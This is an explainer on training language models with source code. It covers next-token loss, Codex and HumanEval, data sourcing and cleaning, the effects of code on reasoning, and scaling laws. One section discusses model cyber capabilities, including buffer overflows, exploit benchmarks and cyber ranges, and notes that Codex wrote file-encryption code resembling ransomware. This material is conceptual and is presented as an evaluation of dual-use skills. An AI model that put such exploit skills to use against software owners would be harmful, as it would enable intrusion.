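# Training Language Models on Code: Scaling, Programming Skill and Security Skill

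## What does it mean to train a language model on software?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Its developers train it on a very large body of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until its predictions improve, rather than writing the rules for those predictions themselves. For general-purpose models, that text includes a great deal of source code, the human-readable instructions that make up software, and later training often includes programming tasks that a computer can grade. The resulting models can write and repair programs, find weaknesses in them and, increasingly, exploit those weaknesses.

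### Predicting the next token

A model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often shorter than a word. In a language such as C or Java, a loop that repeats something ten times might begin `for(i=0;i<10`. A simple split gives nine tokens: `for`, `(`, `i`, `=`, `0`, `;`, `i`, `<` and `10`. In practice, the program that splits the text, called a tokenizer, learns its tokens by merging characters that often occur together, so the boundaries vary between models. The tokenizer for OpenAI's gpt-oss models has 201,088 possible tokens.

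Most programmers could finish that line, an example from *On the Naturalness of Software* (Hindle, Barr and colleagues, 2012). The likely continuation is `;i++){`, which adds one to the counter after each pass and opens the block of instructions to repeat. A language model makes the same guess by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

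The standard measure of success is the loss, also called log-perplexity or cross-entropy. It is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token, then averaging the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.90 to the next three tokens of the loop. The loss is the average of their negative logarithms, about 0.13. A token given a probability of 0.01 would add 4.6 to the sum of those logarithms, so confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. Developers measure loss on text held out of training, because a model can score well on text it has memorized. OpenAI, for instance, uses a fixed set of code from its own codebase, as Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration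 in pretraining loss*.

A model with a low loss predicts well, but the programs it writes may still fail. Post-training, the second stage, trains the model more directly for useful behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. For example, if the task is to print the numbers from 0 to 9, the model writes several programs, a grader runs each one, and training makes the choices that produced the successful programs more likely. Microsoft AI (2026) trained its MAI-Thinking-1 model partly this way, on code-heavy tasks, and tracked its progress by the share of problems it solved in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real repair tasks from Python projects.

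Researchers disagree somewhat about how much each stage contributes. Raschka says that, roughly, pretraining supplies knowledge and post-training gives the model access to it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gives pretraining more weight. He argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many specialised techniques in modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

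### Why code is unusual training material

A reader can usually follow a sentence with a word missing, but one wrong character can change what a program does or stop it from running. For example, a loop that counts up from zero runs ten times if its condition is `i<10` and eleven times if it is `i<=10`. Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness*, trace this brittleness to programmers writing for two audiences, the people who read the code and the machine that executes it. The machine needs strict syntax and almost no ambiguity. A model that has learned only what code tends to look like can therefore produce a program that looks right to a person but fails to run or does the wrong thing.

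Code is also very repetitive. Hindle and colleagues measured this with n-gram models, which predict a token from the few before it, using counts of how often each sequence occurs. They removed the comments from ten Java projects, fitted a model to 90% of each project and tested it on the remaining 10%, then did the same with English texts. On English, the loss levelled off at just under 8 bits per token, about the uncertainty of a choice among 250 equally likely options. On code, it fell in some cases below 2 bits, the uncertainty of a choice among four.

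That gap reflects programmers' habits as well as Java's rigid grammar. Hindle and colleagues fitted a model to one project and tested it on the other nine. It always predicted them less well than its own project, so it had learned local habits as well as the rules of the language. Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu (2018), in *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, likewise concluded that grammar accounts for only part of the repetition and that the rest comes from human choice. They suspect that programmers stick to familiar patterns because code takes effort to read, though their evidence does not establish the reason.

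The pattern holds for modern neural networks too. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found lower loss on code than on ordinary language across a wide range of model sizes, although they measured the two on different test sets. One drawback they point to is that a model learns the common patterns early and then needs much more code to encounter anything new.

Code's most useful property for training is that a computer can run it. Programmers routinely write unit tests, which run a piece of code on known inputs and compare the output with the right answer. No similar check exists for an essay. Unit tests let a developer grade millions of attempts without a human reader, but they catch only the errors that their writers thought of. A test that counts the numbers on the screen will catch the eleven-pass loop. But if the same loop copies data into memory, the program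 may pass every test and still be unsafe.

### Codex and HumanEval

Much of the current work on code models descends from OpenAI's Codex, described in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). The team took models from the GPT-3 family, which had learned mainly from ordinary text, and trained them further on Python. They gathered the code in May 2020 from 54 million public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Dropping files that looked machine-generated or had very long lines left 159 gigabytes. Python programs contain long runs of spaces, so the team added special tokens for them, which cut the number of tokens by about 30%. They then trained the models for 100 billion tokens. Starting from models trained on text, rather than from scratch, made Codex learn faster but, to the team's surprise, did not make the final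 model better. A version of Codex powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot.

Earlier researchers had often graded generated code by its resemblance to a reference solution, but Chen and colleagues showed that wrong programs often resembled the reference as closely as correct ones did. They instead ran the programs to see whether they passed unit tests. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 problems, each with a short description of a function and a set of tests, with an average of 7.7 tests per problem. The team wrote every problem by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many published exercises, and Codex might have been trained on them. The problems vary widely in difficulty. The largest Codex model succeeded in 90% of attempts to write a function that adds one to every number in a list, but in only 0.5% of attempts to write one that undoes a simple scrambling of letters.

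The main score is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. To estimate it, the team generated n = 200 programs for each problem, counted the number c that passed, and averaged this quantity over all the problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, so the fraction is the chance that all k chosen programs fail. For a single attempt, the formula reduces to c/n. If 20 of the 200 programs pass, pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is about 66%.

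| Model | One attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0% | near 0% (smaller GPT models) |
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 11.6% | 27.7% |
| Codex, 300 million parameters | 13.2% | 36.3% |
| Codex, 12 billion parameters | 28.8% | 70.2% |
| Codex-S, 12 billion parameters | 37.7% | 77.5% |

The most telling comparison is between Codex and a GPT model of the same size, which solved no problems on a single attempt. Training Codex took roughly twice as much computing power in total, but GPT models of every size scored near zero, so extra computation alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The result for GPT-J, another group's model, is consistent with this. About 8% of its training dataset was code from GitHub, and it roughly matched a Codex model with a twentieth as many parameters.

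Codex-S was an early case of post-training for code. Chen and colleagues collected about 50,000 further problems from programming contests and open-source projects, removed those that Codex could not solve in 100 tries, and trained the model on correct solutions to the rest. Its score of 77.5% depends on using the tests to pick out a program that works. When the team instead submitted the program to which the model gave the highest average probability, the score was 44.5%.

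Codex was still a weak programmer. Chen and colleagues expected a strong student from an introductory course to outscore it. When they chained simple text-editing steps into one request, each added step cut the success rate by a factor of two to three. Current models are much better programmers. As early as 2025, the programmer Simon Willison used one to port an entire web-page parser from Python to JavaScript in four and a half hours.

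That job needed an agent, a model that repeatedly runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next. An agent repairing a program might run the tests, open the file that caused a failure, change a line and run the tests again. In May 2025, OpenAI reused the name Codex for a software engineering agent and added a notice about it to the original project's web page, *Evaluating large language models trained on code* (2021).

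### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

If the loop that runs eleven times copies characters typed by a user into memory with room for ten, the eleventh character is written into memory that belongs to something else. This is called a buffer overflow. It is a common kind of vulnerability, which is a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner did not permit. An exploit is an input or program that takes advantage of such a flaw. Here it would be text whose eleventh character changes the neighbouring memory in a way that helps the attacker.

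Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) warns against conflating them. To find the overflow, someone has to read the code closely enough to see that the loop runs once too often. To exploit it, they must also work out what lies next to the buffer, which value would do something useful there, and how to get past any protections. Sometimes no such value exists. ExploitGym, a test of exploit-writing, contains 898 real vulnerabilities, and its creators estimate that only 60–70% of them let an attacker run code of their choice, even with the standard protections switched off. Models can also improve more at one skill than the other. Epoch AI judged that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, was a major advance in writing exploits but perhaps a smaller one in finding flaws.

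The two skills also support each other. A working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real, so the software's maintainers don't have to investigate a false alarm.

Many security tests for models are based on exercises used to train human specialists. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the solver breaks into a prepared system to read a hidden string, the flag. A simple challenge might use a website whose login page accepts a deliberately malformed password. A cyber range is a simulated network that takes many steps to attack. The solver might begin on an office computer, steal a password there, use it to reach a server and then take over the whole network. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, uses both, scoring the challenges by pass@1 and the ranges by how many steps the agent completes.

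Most such tests measure attack, but the skills involved are dual use, serving both legitimate and harmful ends. Spotting the overflow lets a maintainer fix it by changing `<=` to `<`, and it also gives an attacker a starting point for an exploit. Chen and colleagues wrote of Codex in 2021 that "discovery is a precursor to exploitation", but they concluded that the model did not materially lower the barrier to making malicious software. In their trials, it never found flaws better or faster than basic scanning tools, which search code for known bad patterns. It struggled to write malicious inputs that trick a database or a command line, though it readily wrote code to encrypt every file in a folder, a building block of ransomware.

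Two claims about training on software build on this. The first is that it drives programming skill, and the gap between Codex and its GPT counterpart is good early evidence for that. The second is that security skill comes with it, whether or not developers aim for it, because understanding why a loop runs once too often is much of what it takes to find an overflow. Codex provided little support for the second claim. It could write working functions but was still poor at finding flaws, and when Chen and colleagues asked for code to create encryption keys, larger models were not clearly more likely than smaller ones to choose safer settings. The researchers still predicted that sufficiently capable models would excel at finding flaws that scanners miss, such as a missing check on whether a user has permission to do something.

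## Why do developers train general models on so much code?

OpenAI made Codex in 2021 by training text models further on 100 billion tokens of Python. Developers of general-purpose models now include code from the start, and in far larger amounts. Microsoft AI pretrained MAI-Thinking-1 on 16.4 trillion tokens of code, about 160 times the amount used for Codex, and code made up more than half of the model's pretraining data.

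### How much code do models get?

For several years, the models trained on the most code were programming specialists. *DeepSeek-Coder* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained on 2 trillion tokens, 87% of them source code and 10% English text related to code. ByteDance Seed's *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes a specialist whose developers collected 6 trillion tokens of code and code-related material. Two more specialists fall between these, according to second-hand figures. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) gives 3.3 to 4.3 trillion tokens for StarCoder2, and *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Source Code Analysis* (2025) gives 5.5 trillion for Qwen2.5-Coder.

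Some general-purpose models have since been trained on more code than DeepSeek-Coder, though code makes up a smaller share of their training data. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam, an open-weight model built for coding, reasoning and agent work, was trained on 8.4 trillion tokens of code, almost five times as many as DeepSeek-Coder. Not every developer emphasizes code this much. According to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), code makes up about 9% of the first and longest training stage and 19% of the second, or roughly 10% overall.

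| Model | Date of report | Type | Pretraining tokens | Share of code | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | January 2024 | specialist | 2 trillion | 87% | Guo and colleagues |
| Seed-Coder | June 2025 | specialist | 6 trillion | all code or code-related | ByteDance Seed |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | June 2026 | general | 30 trillion | 54.6% | Microsoft AI |
| A.X K2 | August 2026 | general | about 8 trillion | about 10% | *A.X K2 Technical Report* |
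| Beam | November 2026 | general, with a focus on coding | 23.8 trillion | 35.5% | Reflection AI |

The table includes none of the strongest public models, which come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. ByteDance Seed wrote in 2025 that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed very little about the training data for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, then among the best programming models. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) put the typical share of code in general-purpose models' training data at 10–30%, which would make MAI-Thinking-1 and Beam unusually code-heavy.

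In 2021, about 8% of GPT-J's training data was code. The share is now four to seven times as high in some general models, but barely higher in A.X K2. This trend is documented only for developers that publish their training recipes, so outsiders cannot tell where the leading closed models fall in that range.

### Where does the code come from?

Most of the code comes from public repositories on GitHub, which hold a project's history as well as its current files. Programmers save their work in commits, each of which records a set of changes and a short message about them. On shared projects, they often group commits into a pull request, a proposal that other programmers discuss before merging it. Microsoft AI counts 7.4 trillion unique tokens as code, and most of them come from these records of changes, with 4.5 trillion from commits and 1.19 trillion from pull requests. About 1.26 trillion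 come from current files.

That record contains information that finished files leave out. Suppose a maintainer fixes a buffer overflow by changing `<=` to `<`. The current file shows only the corrected loop, while the commit also shows the mistake and perhaps an explanation. Microsoft AI gives the model the affected files from before the change and trains it to predict only the change. For pull requests, it also trains the model on the linked bug reports and review comments. The 4.5 trillion tokens probably include these earlier files, which the model receives as context but does not learn to predict. If so, the 54.6% figure overstates how much code the model learns from.

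ByteDance Seed packaged commits more compactly, turning 74 million commits, selected from 140,000 well-maintained repositories, into only about 100 billion tokens. For each commit, the model was given the commit message, the project's introductory file, its folder structure and five relevant files, and had to predict which files changed and how. The token count for pull requests also depends heavily on packaging. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), 12.1 million pull requests yield between 200 billion and 2 trillion tokens, depending on how much of the surrounding project each example includes, so token counts are a poor guide to how much human work went into the data.

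Developers also collect web pages about code, such as tutorials and question-and-answer forums, and some buy data. Microsoft AI acquired datasets from companies it does not name. The three GitHub datasets make up about 94% of its code, so the acquired datasets can have supplied only a small share. Microsoft AI left private customer data out of pretraining unless users had opted in or an agreement covered the use.

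Developers disagree about another source, code written by other models. The data company DatologyAI generated about 800 billion tokens of synthetic code for the Trinity family of models, out of more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, according to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). Such data can include rewritten programs, translations from one programming language to another, code reviews and tests (*Mellum2 Technical Report*, 2026). Microsoft AI used no model-written data in pretraining and tried to remove it from the pages it collected, because it wanted its model to learn from human knowledge and not imitate existing AI models.

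### Turning repositories into training data

A raw copy of GitHub makes poor training data because it contains many copies of the same libraries, automatically generated files, and tables of numbers in files that look like code. It also contains code whose owners restrict its use. Reflection AI used software to detect each file's licence and removed files with restrictive licences.

Simple rules can remove much of the low-quality data. Guo and colleagues dropped files whose lines averaged more than 100 characters and files in which fewer than a quarter of the characters were letters. Rules like these left 32.8% of the data. The team then used a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and a quality model to remove code with syntax errors or poor readability. In the end, 603 million files remained, and Java, Python and C++ made up 45% of them by size. The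 team also ordered each project's files so that each file came after the ones it depends on. A model then usually sees a function's definition before the code that uses it, which helps it predict that code.

Rules cannot detect whether a program makes sense. ByteDance Seed gives the example of a tidy, well-commented Python function that describes the temperature but first checks whether it is both below 0 and above 1, which is never true. To catch such files, the team had a language model grade 222,066 files from 0 to 10 on readability, modularity, clarity and reusability. They trained a smaller model to reproduce the grades, ran it on the whole collection and discarded roughly the worst 10%, which left about 1 trillion unique tokens. The four criteria cover logical errors but not security, so clearly written code with a buffer overflow could still earn a high grade.

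Developers remove duplicates in several passes because a model that sees the same text many times may memorize it. Exact copies are easy to find because identical files have identical hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from their contents. For near-copies, developers use MinHash, which estimates how much the text of two files overlaps, and keep one file from each group of close matches. Microsoft AI added a third pass that compares files by meaning, because programmers often independently write almost the same answer to a well-known exercise.

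Cleaning removes most of the raw data. ByteDance Seed cut its raw GitHub data by about 98% just by removing duplicates and files with syntax errors. Reflection AI started with 2.42 trillion tokens of web pages about code. Removing near-duplicates left 1.17 trillion, filtering by rules cut that to 0.96 trillion, and filtering with a quality model cut it to 0.46 trillion.

### Is good code running out?

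Developers want more good code than they have. Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1 on its code for an average of 2.2 passes, but had so much web text that it left almost half of it unused. Beam's training made 2.3 passes over its code, more than over any other category of its data. A shortage of code matters more than a shortage of text because code needs more training data per parameter, as Luo and colleagues found.

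Two passes over the same data is mild repetition. Earlier research reviewed in *Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026) found that returns diminish after about four passes. Microsoft AI limits each dataset to eight passes. Reflection AI tests the effect of repetition on small trial models. These normally train on too little data to repeat any, so Reflection AI shrinks each source until the trial model repeats it as often as the full-size model will.

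Some of the shortage comes from careless filtering. Reflection AI found that standard filters for web pages would have removed 80–88% of the tokens it kept from pages about code, mathematics and science. That is about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 13% of all its unique data.

Little of the content in commit histories is new, although they look like the largest reserve of code. Chopra, who works at the software company GitLab, measured 306 randomly chosen public repositories and 25 large, mature ones. All the versions of all the files added up to 19 times the size of the current code in a typical repository, and 89 times in a mature one. But most commits change only a few lines, so about 90% of the tokens in a changed file were already there before the change.

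Deduplication tools handle files' version histories poorly. Exact matching removes none of the repetition, because every version differs slightly from the last. Chopra found that a widely used near-duplicate filter cuts a file's history to about two versions, but keeps the current one for only 40–52% of files. Sorting the versions from newest to oldest before filtering raised this to 94%.

Chopra did not train any models, and so did not establish that near-copies do harm. A developer who wants to teach a model to edit code also needs the intermediate versions. But a trillion tokens of commits may contain far less new code than a trillion tokens of current files.

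Repository histories also make it harder to keep test answers out of the training data. The fixes for SWE-bench's repair tasks, for instance, are public, and Chopra found that a fix remains in a median of 18 later versions of the files it changed. Microsoft AI removed the pull requests behind SWE-bench Verified from its pull-request data, but that alone would not remove the same fixes from other datasets.

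### Does code make a model better at anything else?

Developers often justify training general models on code by saying, as ByteDance Seed does, that it also improves a model's general intelligence. Comparing existing models is a weak test of this claim, because models trained on more code usually differ in other ways too. In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) instead trained their own 374-million-parameter models on mixtures of web text and GitHub code.

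They used two designs. In the first, every model got 132 billion tokens while the share of code rose from 0 to 90%, so each token of code replaced one of text. A developer with a fixed budget faces the same trade-off, but any harm could come from the missing text and not from the code. In the second design, every model got 132 billion tokens of text, and the team added code on top. If m is the share of code, then:

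total tokens = 132 billion / (1 − m)

At m = 50%, the model trains on 264 billion tokens, half text and half code. Because this model also trains for longer, the team compared it with one trained on 264 billion tokens of text alone. They repeated each run from five random starting points.

Training on code helped models with tasks whose answers have a formal structure. In one task, the models turned sentences such as "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed" into logical notation. The test sentences combined familiar words and grammar in ways absent from the fine-tuning examples. On the hardest cases in a simplified version of this task, the trend line implied a gain of about 15 percentage points from training on no code to training only on code. Models trained on more code were generally no better at matching brackets, so they had learned more than correct syntax. Code also helped with multiple-choice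 arithmetic, especially with long numbers, although accuracy in the first design peaked when code made up 40–50% of the training data.

Other skills got worse in both designs. Models trained on more code were worse at rewriting sentences, finding the shared meaning of words such as "pyre" and "pyrotechnics", working out what a speaker implied, and answering general-knowledge questions, such as how many legs a horse has.

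Petty and colleagues conclude that code tends to improve performance overall, but their evidence for a general improvement is weak. Across the multiple-choice tasks in the first design, the average effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Code did significantly increase the spread of effects (p = 0.0002), with large and statistically significant gains among the tasks that benefited most (p = 0.005).

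Studies of somewhat larger models suggest that a moderate share of code works best. The best known is *To Code, or Not To Code?* by Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2024), whose largest models had about 2.8 billion parameters. According to Zhao and colleagues' summary, about 25% code gave the best overall performance, and more than 75% severely reduced performance on knowledge tasks. High-quality synthetic code was also more effective than large quantities of web code. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) pooled results from existing models and put the best share for ordinary-language tasks at 15–25%.

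The effect also depends on the kind of reasoning. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared training mixtures with 25%, 35% and 45% code. Among models with 1 billion parameters, those trained on more code tended to score lower on two tests of everyday physical reasoning (correlations of −0.94 and −0.77) and higher on a test of social reasoning (0.51). These correlations show the direction and consistency of the effects but not their size.

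Zhao and colleagues dispute that code itself improves reasoning. They separated standalone programs from pages that mix code with explanation, such as a worked finance problem with a few lines of Python. Then they replaced only the standalone programs with more of all the other training data. The model trained with the programs scored 14.4% lower on mathematics, in relative terms, than the one trained without them. The researchers argue that earlier studies may have credited code with gains that came from the explanations around it. Aryabumi and colleagues, for example, counted web-page markup as code, and markup often surrounds ordinary writing.

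The size of that penalty is doubtful. Zhao and colleagues also trained four models of other sizes and designs, and the average penalty for those was only 1 to 5 points out of 100. One of the most striking results was that the main model did 47% worse with code on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. All four of the other models did better on it with code.

Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The team kept the mixed pages in every run, so they never measured how much those pages help. In a separate experiment, they trained a classifier to recognize the structure of code and used it to select step-by-step mathematical text. Replacing some of the ordinary mathematical data with this text raised average mathematics scores by 17.6%, which suggests that a model can benefit from code-like structure without any code.

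Results from small models may not hold for large ones. Microsoft AI trained two models, each using 23 billion parameters per token, on about 20 trillion tokens. One model's training mixture was about half code, and the other's had more science and mathematics. In small trials and early in the large runs, the science-heavy mixture gave a lower loss on scientific text. Midway through the large runs, the code-heavy mixture overtook it. Microsoft AI suspects that two repetitive sources caused this, and it doesn't credit the code. Those sources supplied 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture and helped small models more than large ones. In a separate analysis, adding code did not seem to help with graduate-level physics.

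### What do developers want from the code?

If better reasoning were the main goal, these experiments would suggest a code share of about 15–25%. Microsoft AI and Reflection AI use much more. Either the best share rises with model size, which nobody has shown, or they want the extra code for something other than reasoning.

The most obvious possible reason is that code makes models better at programming. When Zhao and colleagues removed standalone programs from the training data of a 5-billion-parameter model, its score on HumanEval fell from 49% to 25%, while its average mathematics score rose by only 1.4 points. A company that sells a programming assistant would have little reason to remove those programs for such a small gain in mathematics.

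In one set of trials, Microsoft AI trained 183 small models on 61 data mixtures and found that, past a certain point, mixtures that improved prediction of code worsened prediction of web text. The team therefore decided how much each ability should count and searched for the mixture with the lowest combined loss. The 54.6% share of code reflects those priorities and the data available, so it doesn't show that half code is best for every purpose.

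Training on more code also prepares a model for later training. Between pretraining and reinforcement learning, Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1 on another 3.55 trillion tokens, keeping code at 55% and raising science and mathematics to 35%. The company wanted a strong foundation for reinforcement learning on reasoning, and many of the tasks that a computer can grade are programming tasks. Developers may use these tasks to teach both reasoning and programming, so the two motives are hard to separate.

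Developers may also want to speed up AI research. Much of that research is programming, so a company whose model writes good code can use it to help build the next model. The evidence for this motive in the training reports is circumstantial. Microsoft AI measures how well its models predict the source code of its own training software. A model that does this well should be useful to the engineers who maintain that software, but Microsoft AI's stated reason for using private code is that it is unlikely to have leaked into any model's training data. OpenAI also measures loss on its own codebase, which could be for either reason.

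## How predictably do more code and more compute improve a model?

A large training run costs millions of dollars, so developers usually train many small models first, fit a formula to the results and use it to predict the loss of a large model. This formula, called a scaling law, predicts loss from the number of parameters and training tokens.

For small models trained on code, the best formulas come within about 1% of the measured loss on average. Programming skill is harder to predict, because two models with the same loss can differ greatly in skill. At OpenAI, the loss fell much faster in 2026 than in earlier years, for reasons researchers still dispute.

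### A scaling law, term by term

The best-known formula is the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues proposed in 2022 for models of ordinary language:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. Some of it comes from arbitrary choices, such as whether a programmer names a counter `i`, `n` or `count`, which often can't be predicted from the earlier code in the file. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss added by its limited data. The exponents a and b set how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

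Luo and colleagues fitted this formula to 117 training runs on code. Their models had 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters and learned from 2 to 128 billion tokens of public GitHub code. All of them shared one basic design, and the team adjusted settings such as the learning rate by a fixed rule, so that differences in loss would come from size and data. They measured the loss on 6.3 million tokens from a company's private codebase, which the models were unlikely to have seen. The fit was:

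L(N, D) = 0.2193 + 534.374/N^0.4853 + 76.0743/D^0.2983

A model with 2.27 billion parameters trained on 341 billion tokens has a size penalty of 0.0154 and a data penalty of 0.0276, so its predicted loss is 0.2193 + 0.0154 + 0.0276 = 0.2623. If the developer almost triples the model's size to 6.37 billion parameters and cuts the data to 127 billion tokens, the size penalty falls to 0.0093 but the data penalty rises to 0.0371. The larger model's predicted loss is slightly worse, at 0.2657.

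Both models take about the same amount of compute to train, because training compute is roughly proportional to N × D. Luo and colleagues put it at 5.36 × 10^21 floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of training.

### How much data does code need?

Luo and colleagues trained both of these models, along with a smaller one on more data. The table also includes predictions from a second formula, the Farseer law.

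| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Tokens | Chinchilla prediction | Farseer prediction | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 0.2657 | 0.2593 | 0.2568 |
| 150 | 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 0.2623 | 0.2535 | 0.2538 |
| 424 | 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 0.2629 | 0.2558 | 0.2585 |

The usual recommendation for ordinary language is 20 tokens per parameter. On code, the loss at 150 tokens per parameter was 1.2% lower than at 20, and the loss at 424 was 1.9% higher than at 150. These differences are small, given that the Chinchilla predictions were off by 1.7% to 3.5%. Both formulas also predicted a lower loss at 424 than at 20, but the measured loss was lower at 20. The best ratio for code is probably well above 20, but three models, one at each ratio, are too few to establish that it is 150.

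A small difference in loss can still be worth a lot of money. In the fitted Chinchilla formula, more compute shrinks only the two penalties, and does so slowly. If a developer always uses the best ratio, ten times the compute removes about a third of the two penalties combined. At that rate, lowering the loss by 0.003, the gap between the first two models, takes about 50% more compute.

The exponents explain why code needs so much data. Halving the size penalty takes about four times as many parameters, while halving the data penalty takes about ten times as many tokens. On a fixed budget, a developer who makes the model 1% larger must train it on about 1% less data. The best split is the one where these two changes cancel out:

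a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

For the model with 2.27 billion parameters, the two sides are 0.0075 and 0.0082, so its split between parameters and data is close to the best one. For the model with 6.37 billion, they are 0.0045 and 0.0111, so it would do better with fewer parameters and more data. Because the data penalty shrinks more slowly, the formula implies that the best ratio of data to parameters rises by about 70% with every tenfold increase in compute. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the repetitiveness of code.

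Such ratios would soon exhaust the supply of code. At 150 tokens per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters would need 15 trillion tokens, about twice the 7.4 trillion unique tokens of code that Microsoft AI collected. Luo and colleagues suggest that this shortage helps explain why most prominent code specialists have 32 billion parameters or fewer. The need for fast, cheap responses also keeps them small. The team found no sign in its own runs that larger code models stop improving, though it had suspected this.

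### A more flexible formula

The Chinchilla law assumes that extra data helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. The Farseer law drops that assumption:

L(N, D) = e^(s·N^q + S) + e^(B·N^b + Q) × D^(−e^(A·N^a + E))

The letters here stand for different constants from those in the Chinchilla law. The first term is the loss that a model of size N would reach with unlimited data. The second is the data penalty, and its size and how fast it shrinks now depend on N. With the constants that Luo and colleagues fitted, unlimited further data would lower the loss of a model with 0.2 billion parameters trained on 128 billion tokens by only about 0.03, compared with about 0.08 for a model with 3.8 billion parameters. Because larger models can still improve more after training on the same amount of code, the best ratio climbs even faster than in the Chinchilla law.

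Farseer fitted the 117 runs slightly better, with an average error of 0.82% against 1.03%. Its advantage was greater on the three larger test runs, where its error was 0.1% at the middle ratio and about 1% at the other two. These runs went beyond the range of the original data, with up to 1.7 times as many parameters and 4.4 times as many tokens.

The two formulas give very different predictions for much larger models. The Chinchilla fit has a loss floor of about 0.22, while the Farseer fit falls towards zero as models grow. Luo and colleagues take the Farseer result as a hint that scaling may have no theoretical ceiling. But a loss of zero would mean predicting every token with certainty, including arbitrary names and the wording of comments. A safer conclusion is that models of this size are too far from any floor to show where it is.

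### Can ordinary text replace some of the code?

Text is easier to find than good code, so Luo and colleagues tested whether it could make up for a shortage. They repeated all 117 runs with a mixture of 70% code and 30% text, and then again with 30% code and 70% text. They compared models trained on the same amount of code, so the text was extra training data. For example, a model trained on 100 billion tokens of code would also get 43 billion tokens of text in the first mixture and 233 billion in the second.

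Despite this extra training, larger models predicted code worse when their training data included text. At 0.94 billion parameters, training on code alone gave the lowest loss at every ratio of data to parameters. Similarly, Codex ended up no better for having started from a model trained on text.

The fitted curves suggest that mixing text into the code helps very small models, but this is an extrapolation, since the smallest model the team trained had about 200 million parameters. In the curves for 31.6 million parameters, the mixture with 70% code beat pure code until the model had read almost 300 tokens of code per parameter. The mixture with 30% code was best only below five tokens per parameter.

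None of these runs measured how well a model understands requests written in English. A general-purpose model needs to train on text to do that, regardless of how the text affects its loss on code.

### Programming languages scale differently

A single formula for all code hides differences between languages such as Python, Java and Rust. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code: Every Programming Language Matters*, fitted a separate Chinchilla law to each of seven languages. Their 420 training runs covered, for each language, ten model sizes from 0.1 to 3.1 billion parameters and six amounts of data from 2 to 64 billion tokens.

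Python gained the most from larger models and more data, and Rust gained much less. Python also had the highest irreducible loss, followed by JavaScript, TypeScript and Go, then Rust and Java, which were about equal, and finally C#. The researchers explain this order by how much freedom each language gives the programmer. Python allows many styles, whereas C# requires programmers to state what kind of value many parts of a program hold. C# users also name things consistently, so a model has less to guess.

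Training on a second language can also lower a model's loss on the first. The team trained models on 128 billion tokens, either in two passes over 64 billion tokens of one language or in one pass over 64 billion tokens of each of two languages. Adding C# cut the loss on Java from 0.903 to 0.718. Python was the exception, as five of the six possible partners raised its loss slightly, by 0.007 to 0.021, and only Java lowered it.

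These gains may be larger than a developer would see with ordinary GitHub code, because the team's collection contained equivalent programs in several languages. The Java and C# training data, for example, may have included many of the same algorithms.

To choose how much of each language to include, Yang and colleagues extended the formula:

L(N, D; p) = A/N^a(p) + B/Dₓ^b(p) + E(p)

Here p is the list of each language's share of the data. The exponents and the irreducible loss are averages over the languages, weighted by those shares. Dₓ is the effective amount of data:

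Dₓ = D × (1 + γ Σ pᵢ pⱼ τᵢⱼ)

The coefficient τᵢⱼ comes from the experiments with pairs of languages and reflects how much language j helps with language i, while γ scales the overall effect. In the formula, mixing two languages that help each other therefore has the same effect as adding data.

The team tested the idea on two models with 1.5 billion parameters, each trained on 350 billion tokens of code and 50 billion of text. One model's code was split equally among all seven languages. The other's included more Python and less of the languages where improvement levels off early, such as Rust. The second model scored higher on average at writing programs and translating them between languages, and was not much worse in any language. With only one model of each kind, this is encouraging but not strong evidence.

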